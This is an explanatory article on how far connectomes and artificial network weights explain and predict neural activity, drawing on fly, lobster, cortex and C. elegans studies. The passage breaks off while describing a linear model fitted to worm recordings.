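# Does mapping the structure of a neural system explain and predict its behaviour?

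## What a structural map contains and what it could be asked to predict

A structural map of a neural system lists the system's parts and the connections between them. For an animal, the map is a connectome, which charts the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. For an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, the map is the full list of weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit drives another. Both maps show how a system is built, but it is a separate question whether someone with the map can also explain what the system does, predict what it will do next, or rule out things it must never do. Neuroscientists were arguing about this long before anyone had mapped the brain of an adult animal as complex as a fly.

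Some people concerned with AI safety hope that a machine built as a close copy of a brain would be more predictable than today's neural networks. Others try to work out how today's networks compute by studying their internals, a field called mechanistic interpretability.

### Neurons and units

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and, if their combined effect is strong enough, sends out a signal, usually as a train of brief electrical pulses. The signal passes to the next cell at a synapse. At a chemical synapse, the sending neuron releases a neurotransmitter, a substance that makes the receiving neuron either more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). Two neurons often share many synapses. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the brain of a female fruit fly and treats all the synapses from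 neuron A to neuron B as one connection. A typical connection has fewer than ten synapses, though 27 connections have more than a thousand.

Artificial networks share only the outline of this arrangement. Each unit is a number in a computer's memory. The network computes it by taking a weighted sum of the values of other units and putting the sum through a simple function, then passes the result on. These values, called activations, change with every input, while the weights normally stay fixed after training. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) explains that a language model's weights start out random and that an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them wherever the model's predictions differ from the original text. The weights therefore correspond to the connectome, and the activations to the electrical activity in a living brain.

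### One equation for both

A single equation, standard in theoretical neuroscience, covers a simplified brain and a simple artificial network alike:

τ dr/dt = −r + f(g W r + b + I)

Here r lists the activity level of each neuron, and dr/dt is the rate at which those levels change. W is a table with a row and a column for every neuron. The entry in row B, column A is the strength of the connection from A to B, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. Multiplying W by r therefore adds up everything each neuron receives from the others. The gain g scales that sum. The bias b shifts it up or down and represents excitability, or how close a neuron is to firing when it receives no input. I is input from outside the network, such as light falling on the eye. The function f turns the total into activity, and a common choice is zero for negative totals and a straight rising line for positive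 ones. The term −r makes activity die away when input stops, and the time constant τ sets how slowly that happens.

Suppose neuron A connects to neuron B with a strength of 10. A is active at level 2, the gain is 0.1, and there is no outside input, so B receives 0.1 × 10 × 2 = 2. If B's bias is −1, the total is 1 and B settles at an activity of 1. With the same wiring but a bias of −3, the total is −1 and B stays silent.

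If a computer advances the equation in steps of length τ, the decay term cancels and each step becomes "new r = f(g W r + b + I)", which is the rule a basic artificial network follows, generally with g equal to 1. Language models need more terms because they contain an operation (attention) in which the activations themselves set how strongly one piece of the text acts on another. Those terms are also in the program, where its owner can look them up.

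| Symbol | Meaning | Brain with a connectome | Artificial network, for its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | strength and sign of each connection | estimate, from synapse counts and likely neurotransmitters | exact |
| g | gain | open | exact |
| b | excitability | open | exact |
| τ | time constant | open | exact, or absent |
| f | response function | open; the modeller picks one | exact |
| I | outside input | partly under the experimenter's control | exact |
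| r | activity | recordings from some of the neurons | every activation readable |

"Physiology" here means the properties that a simulation needs but a connectome leaves out: each neuron's excitability, gain and time constant, and the strength of each synapse. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) bases its theory on the same division, with the connectome known and the properties of single neurons unknown. Neural activity is also hard to record. By Schons's figures, single-cell recordings reach about 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish and half of those in the worm *C. elegans*, but only 2% in a mouse and 1% in a fruit fly.

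The size of the gap depends on how much a modeller assumes. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of the fly's motion-vision pathways with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. In a connectome-constrained model like this one, the connections come from a connectome, and the modellers assume or fit the rest. The map, together with the assumption that all neurons of one cell type behave alike, reduced the unknowns from well over a million connection weights to 734 numbers: a time constant and a resting potential (in effect τ and b) for each cell type, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. These remaining unknowns still matter, because each applies to hundreds of neurons or connections at once.

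### Why W is only an estimate

Even the part of the equation that a connectome does supply contains errors. Researchers can count synapses in electron microscope images, but the count is a proxy for connection strength. Dorkenwald and colleagues point out that simulations of the fly brain set strength in proportion to synapse count, either across the whole brain or within each pair of cell types, although an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one. Whether a connection excites or inhibits is also inferred. Software predicts each neuron's neurotransmitter from the images, and modellers then treat acetylcholine as excitatory and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. In their review of the field in *Connectomes*, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) note that glutamate can have either effect in the fly, depending on the receiving neuron's receptor.

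Some connections are missing from the fly maps altogether. The maps cover only chemical synapses, because the images are not sharp enough to show electrical ones, where current flows directly from cell to cell. (The worm's connectome includes both.) Many chemical synapses are also missing, because they sit on thin branches that neither software nor human checkers could attach to a neuron. Software detected around 130 million synapses in the female fly brain, and the connectome includes 54.5 million of them as links between two reconstructed neurons. This mainly affects weak connections. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that the reconstruction captures nearly all connections with more than nine synapses, so the large entries of W are much more reliable than the small ones.

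What counts as one entry in the map is also debatable. The fly's visual system contains a giant cell, CT1, that receives input from 5,080 neurons and sends output to 6,399. Its branches work somewhat independently, so Lappalainen and colleagues modelled it as many separate compartments.

Finally, a connectome describes one animal at one moment. Learning changes the strength of synapses, and neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole circuits respond) can make the same wiring behave differently in a hungry fly and a fed one. In the equation, W, g and b all change during the animal's life, and the map records only the value of W at that moment. Kyllmann and Keesey conclude that connectomes are necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system. It is easier to defend the claim that they are not sufficient than the claim that they are necessary, because neuroscientists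 had worked out much about the fly's motion vision from physiology and genetics before they had the wiring.

### How far mapping has come

The first connectome, of *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986 and covered 302 neurons. It took a decade, and skilled researchers spent much of that time tracing neurons with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images. The word "connectome" dates only from 2005, according to Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable*. Connectomes of a few other small animals followed the first, including a sea squirt larva and a marine worm larva, and then a fruit fly larva with about 3,000 neurons.

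Mapping the adult fly was a much larger task. Laboratories now image the brain in slices a few dozen nanometres thick or less, and software aligns the images, traces the neurons through them and detects the synapses. People then correct the software's mistakes, which is the slow part. For the female brain that Dorkenwald and colleagues published in 2024, with its 139,255 neurons, correction took an estimated 33 person-years. That map stops at the neck. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in *Nature* in 2026, maps both the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, in another female with roughly 160,000 neurons. This lets researchers follow a pathway from a sense organ through the brain to a leg muscle within one individual. However, only 18% of the detected synapses have an identified cell on both sides, so the map is less complete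 than its neuron count suggests.

A map of the whole male fruit fly central nervous system followed on 3 September 2026, when *Cell* published *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026). It contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), reports that the correction work took 44 person-years and that 40.1% of synaptic connections had both ends on a corrected neuron.

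A map of one fly might describe only that individual, so it helps to have maps of more than one. Where the 2024 brain map overlaps with an earlier partial map of another female, the numbers of cells of each type and the strong connections largely agree. The main neurons of the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, vary much more.

Mapping is further behind in vertebrates. Januszewski and Jain describe a fully corrected map of the larval zebrafish brain as upcoming. In the mouse, researchers have mapped only pieces, including a portion of the visual cortex that the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, helped lead the work to reconstruct. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* notes that nearly 12,000 neurons in this portion were also recorded in the same animal while it was alive, which makes the map more valuable than its size suggests. The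 largest block of rodent brain that anyone had imaged by late 2025 measured about one cubic millimetre. A whole mouse brain has some 70 million neurons, and a human brain has 86 billion. Schons puts the cost of reconstruction in mice at more than $1,000 per neuron, or over $70 billion for one mouse brain at today's prices.

### Explanation, prediction and guarantee

People who ask whether a map lets us "understand" a system may mean different achievements. Three of these are worth distinguishing, roughly in order of increasing difficulty.

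An **explanation** is an account of which parts produce a behaviour and how, which someone can check by changing those parts. Suppose the kitchen light dims whenever the fridge starts up. An electrician finds that both are on the same circuit, moves the fridge to another one, and the dimming stops. The equivalent in a nervous system is a perturbation test, in which researchers stimulate, silence or remove a part and compare the effect with what the account implies. An account based on wiring alone is a hypothesis until someone tests it this way. Dorkenwald and colleagues offer a good one about the ocelli, three small extra eyes on top of the fly's head. Neurons downstream receive inhibition from the ocellus on their own side and excitation from the one on the other side, which suggests a circuit that rolls the fly until its ocelli face the light.

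A **prediction** is a statement, made beforehand, of what the system will do. A tide table is the everyday case. It gives the time of high water next Tuesday, and a harbour master could compile a decent one from past records with no idea why tides occur, which is why the order of difficulty is only rough. The same table is of little use for working out what a new breakwater would do to the harbour, or how high the water will stand in a storm worse than any on record. Predictions about neural systems differ in the same way:

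- *Recorded activity.* The model has to match measurements that its builders did not use, taken under familiar conditions.
- *The effect of an intervention.* The model has to give the right result when an experimenter switches a part on or off.
- *Behaviour in new situations.* The model has to hold up where neither the system nor the modeller has been before.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the next. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* reports a test of this on networks fitted to electrical recordings from the brain. The generic networks that most of the field uses did poorly at predicting the effects of optogenetic interventions, in which experimenters control chosen neurons with light.

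A map can prompt correct predictions about interventions even without a simulation. In one case that Kyllmann and Keesey review, researchers found eight neurons in the connectome of the male nerve cord with synapses onto the giant fibre neurons, which trigger the fly's escape. They predicted that these eight would modulate the escape circuit, and activating them with light did make the giant fibres more excitable. However, they predicted only that an effect would exist between closely connected neurons, not how large it would be. *Distributed control circuits* computes how strongly any neuron could influence any other, producing about 24 billion scores. It treats every neuron as a simple adder and weights each connection by its share of the receiving cell's synapses. The paper describes the scores as "no substitute for experiments", and they carry no sign, so a high score may mean strong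 excitation or strong inhibition.

A **guarantee** is a proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. For example, a sieve with two-millimetre holes will hold back every rigid ball three millimetres across, however hard it is shaken, so nobody has to test each ball. This guarantee is narrow and does not cover soft balls or a torn mesh. No number of successful predictions adds up to a guarantee, because an untested input may still break the pattern.

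The difference between the table's two columns matters most for proofs. The owner of an artificial network has its complete equation, so a proof about the equation is also a proof about the network, provided it accounts for computer rounding. Whether anyone can find such a proof for a network of useful size is a mathematical and practical problem. For a fly, a mathematician could at best prove something about a model with estimated weights and assumed physiology. Applying the result to the animal would also require an argument, based on measurements, that the model's errors are too small to matter.

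## Theory: what wiring alone can and cannot determine

The smallest network that shows the problem has two neurons, each of which inhibits the other. With the bias and the time constant both set to 1, and no outside input, the standard equation for neural activity becomes:

dr₁/dt = −r₁ + max(0, 1 − g r₂)

dr₂/dt = −r₂ + max(0, 1 − g r₁)

The wiring diagram is complete and exact: two inhibitory connections of equal strength. Only the gain g is unknown.

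If g is 0.5, both neurons settle at 0.67, whatever levels they start from. If g is 2, they can also balance, at 0.33 each, but this state is unstable. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that, while both neurons are active, the difference between them changes at a rate of (g − 1) times its current size. The difference therefore shrinks when g is below 1. When g is 2, it grows about 2.7-fold in each unit of time, so if neuron 1 starts a thousandth ahead, neuron 2 loses all its drive within about six units. Neuron 2's activity then decays to zero, while neuron 1's rises to 1 and stays there.

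The gain also determines how the pair responds to an experimenter's intervention. Suppose neuron 1 is the active one whenever the pair is unbalanced, and the experimenter gives neuron 2 an extra input of 1.5, then later removes it.

| Gain | Resting state | Effect of the extra input to neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | both at 0.67 | neuron 2 silences neuron 1, but both return to 0.67 afterwards |
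| 2 | neuron 1 at 1, neuron 2 silent | neuron 2 takes over and stays on afterwards |
| 5 | neuron 1 at 1, neuron 2 silent | none |

So the same wiring diagram describes both a circuit that always returns to balance and a switch that stores which side an experimenter last pushed. Gains of 2 and 5 produce identical activity at rest and can be told apart only by stimulating the circuit.

The wiring does limit the neurons' activity, because each can only subtract from the other's input. Without external input, neither can settle above 1 at any positive gain. This limit is weak, and deriving it also requires knowing the bias.

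### Filling the gap with recordings

In a network of thousands of neurons, nobody can try every combination of gains and biases. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar therefore developed a theory of how much the wiring leaves undetermined, and tested it on pairs of simulated networks. The "teacher" network stands in for a brain. The "student" network has exactly the same connections as the teacher, but not the same gains, biases and other single-neuron parameters. Training adjusts the student's parameters until it matches the teacher on whatever data the researchers supply. The researchers then check whether the student also matches the teacher in neurons whose activity they left out of the training data.

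The preprint of this work, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reports that a connectome often does not determine a network's activity, even when the network's task is known. Similarly, some simulations of the fly's visual system score equally well on a task but use different mechanisms. When the student had to reproduce recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons as well as perform the task, it could infer the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance. Students without the connectome failed to do this.

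The number of unknowns helps explain the difference. If the wiring is known, a network of 1,000 neurons, each with its own gain and bias, has 2,000 unknowns. If the wiring is unknown too, there are up to a million more, and many more combinations of values fit the same recordings but mispredict the activity of the unrecorded neurons.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that how many neurons must be recorded to predict the rest depends on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly how many independent patterns it takes to describe what all the neurons are doing), not on the size of the network. The networks they tested included two with the wiring of fly circuits, one that drives movement in the larva and the head-direction system, which tracks which way the fly is facing. If a hundred neurons all rise and fall with a single heading, recordings from a few of them reveal most of what the rest are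 doing, but if the hundred vary independently, a small sample isn't enough.

This is encouraging for work on large brains, because even the 1% of a fruit fly's neurons that single-cell recording reaches is more than a thousand cells. However, dimensionality is a property of the neural activity and can change with behaviour, so a sample that is large enough while a fly turns on the spot may be too small once it starts courting or fighting.

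A prediction can be accurate even if some parameters are wrong. In the two-neuron circuit, raising the gain from 0.5 to 2 transforms the activity, but raising it from 2 to 5 leaves the activity of both neurons unchanged. In larger networks, two changes can also cancel, for example when a neuron's gain goes up and its bias goes down. Recordings constrain only the combinations of parameters that alter the recorded activity. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, which estimates 31 parameters of a circuit in the crab, likewise describes neural systems as robust to some parameter changes and highly sensitive to others. Errors in the unconstrained combinations don't affect predictions of activity under familiar conditions, but they can matter when someone stimulates or removes a neuron, as they did in the last two rows of the table.

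The theory also ranks neurons by how much recording each one would improve later predictions, so a laboratory could choose which ones to record before the experiment. Lappalainen and colleagues add that inferring function from wiring is more likely to work when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in real brains. This makes sense because a mostly empty table W rules out most of the routes a signal could take, far more than a full table of uncertain strengths would.

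These teachers are an easy case in one respect, because they obey the same kind of equation as their students and the students' wiring contains no errors. A real fly's connectome has gaps and errors, and fitted gains and biases can make up for only some of them.

### Many circuits, one rhythm

The two-neuron circuit shows that one wiring diagram can produce several behaviours. Different parameters or mechanisms can also produce the same behaviour. Biologists call this degeneracy, and the best-known demonstration concerns a lobster's stomach.

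A small cluster of neurons there, the stomatogastric ganglion, generates the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts one after another in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven inhibitory synapses. They used five or six strengths for each synapse, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed. They also used five or six versions of each neuron, with different intrinsic conductances (how readily currents flow through the cell's own membrane). They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

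The neurons burst in the right order in 4,047,375 of these circuits (20%). As a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as cycle length and the gaps between bursts, with recordings from 99 lobsters. The rhythms of 452,516 circuits (2.2%) fell within the lobsters' range on all 15 features.

The circuits that passed had little in common. They included all 150 possible combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, including zero, so some working circuits lacked a connection that was strong in others. The seventh synapse, between the two neurons that follow the pacemaker, was almost always weak in the working circuits and is also weak in real lobsters. Among simulated circuits with identical synapses but different neurons, some produced a normal rhythm, some had neurons that fired in the wrong order, and some had a neuron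 that fell silent or burst irregularly.

Almost half a million circuits produced a realistic rhythm, so nobody could identify a lobster's circuit from its rhythm alone. But nearly 98% of the circuits failed, so someone who knew only which neurons connect, and picked the connection strengths and the neurons at random from the same lists, would get a realistic rhythm about once in 45 attempts. That figure depends on the lists and on the test. Prinz and colleagues suggested that fewer circuits might pass if they also had to respond properly to neuromodulators, which make the real circuit produce many other patterns.

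Degeneracy does not depend on the details of their model. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes one collection of circuits that all produce the same sequence of bursts, even though seven of their 15 parameters each vary over more than 94% of the allowed range.

Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic*, built 100 versions of the pyloric circuit with similar rhythms but very different parameters. They changed either the synapses or the neurons' intrinsic conductances by random amounts, a thousand times for each size of change. In all 100 versions, the rhythm broke down more easily when they changed the intrinsic conductances. This makes the rhythm harder to predict from wiring, because a connectome doesn't include those conductances. Part of the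 difference in robustness may be due to the number of conductances altered, which was 27 in each intrinsic disturbance and seven in each synaptic one.

Other circuits may well differ. *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* modelled the leech's heartbeat using measurements from six animals and found that synaptic strengths were critical to the relative timing of the motor neurons, which varies greatly between leeches. A wiring diagram does not show whether a circuit depends on synaptic strengths in this way.

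Degeneracy is a problem for explanation as well as prediction. A simulation may reproduce an animal's behaviour through a different mechanism, so a match in behaviour doesn't show that the two work the same way. Researchers studying small artificial networks have also found several circuits that each seem to explain the same behaviour. Perturbation tests can narrow down the candidates. The 100 circuits that Fournier and colleagues built produced similar rhythms but differed in how much disturbance they could withstand, so experimenters could rule out some of them by disturbing a real circuit.

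### When small errors grow

Even if researchers measured the wiring, strengths, gains and biases in the equation, their measurements would contain errors, and in some networks a small error is enough to qualitatively change the activity.

In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) used anatomical data to model the vision-related areas of the macaque cortex. Many of the model's deeper layers were almost silent, so the researchers increased the outside input to those layers. An increase of a few percent made firing rates unrealistically high. In a simplified mathematical version of the model, the tipping point was an increase of about 0.77%, and estimates of such an input are unlikely to be nearly that precise.

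Schuecker and colleagues then required that no part of the model be silent and that activity not grow out of control, and calculated which connections would have to change to meet these requirements. Small changes, within the uncertainty of the anatomical data, produced realistic activity in each layer and area. As in the work of Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, a little knowledge of the activity compensated for large uncertainty about the parameters.

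Chaos also limits what wiring can predict, because tiny differences in a chaotic network keep growing until two runs that began almost identically no longer match moment by moment, even though both show the same general kind of activity. Yu and Huang (2024), in *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction*, generated activity from a random network of 200 neurons and trained a second network on it, which recovered the connection weights almost exactly. At a gain of 0.8, where activity dies away, and at 1.2, where it repeats in a cycle, the second network also predicted the original's future activity correctly. At a gain of 2, where the original was chaotic, the predictions matched for a while and then diverged, at different times for different neurons.

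Yu and Huang give a formula for how long such a prediction lasts:

T = (1/λ) ln(δ/e)

Here e is the error after the first step, δ is the largest acceptable error, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. Because of the logarithm, greater accuracy extends the prediction only slightly. If λ is 0.1 per millisecond, making the first error ten times smaller adds only 23 milliseconds, however accurate the model was before. The network's collective behaviour is much easier to identify than its exact course, provided the errors in the weights are small.

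The cortex does seem to amplify small disturbances. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from neurons in the part of the rat's cortex that handles whisker signals. They estimated that a single extra spike (one electrical pulse) causes about 28 additional spikes among the neurons that receive it. By their calculation, this amplification causes fluctuations of 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts in a neuron's voltage that carry no information. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire rather than exactly when.

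Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, followed such disturbances through a simulated piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons. They saved the simulation's complete state and restarted it from there twice, with different random noise each time. The largest source of noise was the synapses, which often fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as in two unrelated runs. They then made the noise identical in both runs and added one spike to one neuron in one of them. The runs diverged more slowly but eventually differed about as much as before.

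The two runs had the same wiring, physiology and starting state. If real cortex behaves like this model, even a perfect copy would diverge from the original within a fraction of a second, and no improvement in mapping would prevent this.

Much of the circuit's activity was still predictable. The number of spikes most neurons fired per second varied far less between runs than it would if they fired at random. And when the circuit received input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, the timing of its spikes briefly repeated to the millisecond. London and colleagues may therefore be right about the noise but underestimate how well a strong input can override it.

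A fair test of a brain simulation should therefore not require the exact time of every spike, but it can reasonably require the right firing rates, responses to input and frequency of each behaviour. In the two-neuron circuit with a gain of 2, for example, if the starting levels are random and nearly equal, it is hard to predict which neuron will win, but one certainly will, and each will win about half the time over many trials. Even correct averages do not rule out rare exceptions.

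### Learning physiology from images

Recordings are one way to supply the physiology that a connectome lacks. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, March 2026) proposes estimating it from images of the tissue. Electron microscopes show the size and shape of a synapse but not most of the molecules that determine how it works. Researchers can label many of those molecules and see how they are arranged by using expansion microscopy, which involves swelling the tissue before imaging it. A machine-learning system would then learn to convert the labelled images into the numbers a simulation needs. Kording and colleagues call this system an "ultrastructure-to-dynamics compiler", after the programs that turn source code into instructions a computer can run.

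The compiler would give a range of likely values for each parameter, with a measure of uncertainty. For a synapse, the parameters would include its strength, its speed and how randomly it releases transmitter. Some evidence suggests that images contain this information. In certain classes of synapse, size and cell type already predict a substantial part of the variation in strength. However, synapses that look alike can behave differently.

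To train the compiler, researchers would need to record how living cells and synapses respond to controlled disturbances, such as drugs or pulses of light, and then label and image the same cells and synapses. Kording and colleagues think useful coverage would probably take hundreds of classes and states of synapses and cells, with several kinds of disturbance for each. No standardised collection of this sort exists. Existing datasets that combine structure with activity mostly lack molecular labels, controlled disturbances or direct measurements of currents.

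The case for the compiler rests largely on cost. It needs training data only on components such as synapses and stretches of nerve fibre, and once trained it could be applied to any suitably labelled map. Imaging is also improving much faster than recording. According to rough estimates collected by Kording and colleagues, a dollar bought about a hundred times as much expansion-microscope imaging in 2024 as in 2015. The scale of electrical recordings doubles only about every seven years.

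They also list reasons why the method might fail. Counting the receptors at a synapse does not reveal how many work, since that can depend on chemical changes that current labels miss or that disappear after death. A neuron's excitability depends on its recent activity, and a fixed piece of tissue may preserve little trace of that. The method might succeed in circuits that are much the same in every animal but not in the more variable cortex of mammals. Small errors in millions of parameters could also add up. Kording and colleagues expect the simulations to need recalibrating against large-scale measurements of activity, and cite Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory on this point. The compiler would therefore reduce the need for recordings but not remove it.

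The Blue Brain Project, an earlier attempt to build simulations from the bottom up, produced the cortex model that Nolte and colleagues used. Kording and colleagues think the project delivered a lot of modelling software while the measurements needed to set the parameters remained scarce. They want to collect the measurements first and agree publicly on the tests before anyone sees the results. For instance, a compiler would have to predict how a circuit responds to a drug or stimulation that was not used to train the compiler.

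They suggest starting with the retina, where researchers can control the light coming in and record the spikes going out. They accept that if the method fails even there, the programme fails. They also suggest testing it in *C. elegans*. The worm's wiring has been available for decades, so an experiment could show how much molecular labels add to predictions from the connectome alone.

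## Recordings from a fully mapped animal: the worm C. elegans

For 35 years after the worm's connectome appeared, researchers could not properly compare it with whole-brain activity because they struggled to tell which neuron in a recording was which. In 2021 a team led by Eviatar Yemini introduced NeuroPAL, a colour code for identifying individual neurons under the microscope. The team then found no correlation between recordings and the connectome. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, some researchers could not believe the result, while others found it natural and likened it to the difference between hardware and software. A second team replicated the result the following year.

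Recordings like these can't measure how one neuron influences another. Two neurons can be active together because a third drives both, and the influence of a neuron that stays silent can't be observed. Measuring influence requires switching a neuron on and seeing how others respond. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) did this for almost every neuron in the worm's head.

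### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Their worms carried three genetic additions. One let the researchers activate neurons with light, another made each neuron glow according to its calcium level, which rises when the neuron is active, and the third was NeuroPAL. The researchers held each worm still but awake under a microscope, aimed a laser pulse of 0.3 or 0.5 seconds at a single neuron, and recorded the other neurons' responses. They moved on to a new target every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm.

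The pooled recordings from 113 worms cover 23,433 pairs of a stimulated neuron and a possible responder, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. The number of recordings per pair ranges from 1 to 59.

In 1,310 pairs (6%), the response was consistent enough for Randi and colleagues to call the neurons functionally connected. A separate test identified pairs that reliably showed no response, and many pairs passed neither test, so 6% is a lower bound on the share of pairs that are functionally connected. Inhibition made up 11% of the functional connections, which is probably an underestimate because a drop in activity is visible only in a neuron that was already active.

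Neurons joined by a direct connection were the most likely to be functionally connected, and the likelihood fell as the shortest route between two neurons grew longer. But a large fraction of the directly wired pairs reliably showed no response. The functionally connected pairs were on average 2.1 connections apart, so either signals often travel through intermediate neurons or they also travel by some other means.

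### Why the anatomical model failed

A silent pair of wired neurons does not have to contradict the connectome. Suppose neuron A excites neuron C with a strength of 0.2. A also excites neuron B with a strength of 0.5, and B inhibits C with a strength of −0.4. The route through B contributes 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.2, which cancels the direct connection, so stimulating A has no lasting effect on C. Without the direct connection, A would inhibit C even though no synapse joins them. In a network whose neurons respond in proportion to their input, the total effect of each neuron on each other one is

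W + W² + W³ + …

where W is the table of connection strengths, W² adds up all the routes of two connections, W³ those of three, and so on, provided the terms shrink fast enough for the sum to settle.

A fair comparison therefore has to include every route. Randi and colleagues simulated the network. They took connection strengths from the connectome and signs from gene expression, and made common assumptions about time constants and other physiology. They then stimulated each simulated neuron in turn and compared the results with the atlas.

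The pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response tended to respond more strongly in real worms. However, the simulation predicted the size of the responses poorly. Its R² was below zero, which means that using the average response as the prediction for every pair would have been more accurate. Some pairs that the simulation predicted would barely respond had large responses.

One possible reason was that the connections' strengths and signs were wrong. The researchers therefore chose the strengths and signs that best fit the atlas, without adding any connection that the connectome lacks. The match improved but remained poor. They acknowledge that the simulation's other assumptions, such as its time constants, may account for part of the disagreement.

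They also tested whether the atlas could predict which neurons' activity rises and falls together without stimulation. Synapse counts were poor predictors, and the anatomical simulation was somewhat better. A simulation built from the atlas's measured responses predicted best. This comparison slightly overstates the atlas's advantage, because its predictions improved markedly when the researchers stimulated only six simulated neurons, which they had chosen to give the best match.

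### Signals outside the synapses

The atlas could also differ from the wiring because some signals never cross a synapse. Neuropeptides are small signalling molecules that neurons release from packets called dense-core vesicles. They diffuse through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor, so a map of synapses doesn't show where they go. A "wireless" connectome of the worm, also from 2023, maps which neurons could signal to each other this way. The Transmitter reports that the average neuron has more of these potential links than synaptic ones.

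Neuroscientists knew neuropeptides mainly for slowly changing how excitable neurons are. To test whether they also carry fast signals, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms without a working copy of *unc-31*, a gene that dense-core vesicles need to release their contents. The mutants had proportionally fewer functional connections. Their responses also matched the anatomical simulation better, though still poorly.

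The neuron RID is the clearest example. It has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB. In normal worms all three responded strongly, while in the mutants the responses were weaker or absent. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons are two or three connections long and depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four worm connectomes. All three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes.

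Randi and colleagues then found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but reliably unresponsive in the mutants. These signals were about as fast as the rest, and some took less than a second. The loss of a response in mutants does not prove that a neuropeptide carried the signal, because the *unc-31* mutation also blocks the release of other chemicals, such as dopamine, and affects the worm throughout its life. However, most of the 53 pairs have a matching neuropeptide and receptor, which makes neuropeptides a much more convincing explanation.

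Neuropeptides can give a connection the opposite sign from the one you would predict from its neurotransmitter alone. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but its overall effect on AIY is excitatory because of a neuropeptide.

### Groups and hubs

A connectome might still reveal the brain's overall organisation even if it is a poor guide to individual pairs of neurons. Researchers often look in connectomes for communities (groups of neurons with many connections among themselves) and for a "rich club" of hubs densely connected to one another. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues looked for both features in the wiring and in the atlas (*Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, 2024; final version in *PRX Life*, 2025).

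The communities in the two networks overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance. The exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. Its neurons have almost no connections to the rest of the nervous system and form their own community in both networks. But they were less isolated in the atlas than in the connectome, perhaps because some of them release neuropeptides that act elsewhere.

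The networks also had different hubs. Of the 16 neurons in the signalling network's rich club, a group of densely interconnected hubs, only AVEL and AVER were also in the wiring's rich club. This left–right pair helps to control backward movement. Across all the neurons, a neuron's number of wired connections correlated only weakly with its number of functional ones (r = 0.22). The wiring runs mostly forward from sensory neurons through interneurons to motor neurons, but the atlas showed no appreciable forward direction.

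Some of this difference may come from the method. Neurons that the researchers had recorded or stimulated more often tended to have more functional connections (r = 0.71), although Dvali and colleagues found that this could not fully explain the hubs. They also treated each connection in both networks as either present or absent, which discards its strength. And a functional connection can span many synapses, so the two networks would differ somewhat even if every signal travelled along the mapped connections.

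Hubs in the wiring do have some bearing on activity. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes an earlier experiment in which inhibiting several hub neurons disrupted the usual correlations across the brain. It is safer to conclude that a neuron's number of connections is a poor guide to its influence than that it is no guide at all.

### The same wiring with fitted strengths

Matthew Creamer and Andrew Leifer, two members of the Princeton group behind the atlas, then worked with their colleague Jonathan Pillow to fit a linear model to recordings from the atlas. They describe it in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (2024), a preprint they revised in May 2026. The model's response function f is a straight line, and the model also includes random noise. The researchers fixed a weight at zero wherever the connectome has no synapse and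 estimated all the other weights from the recordings.

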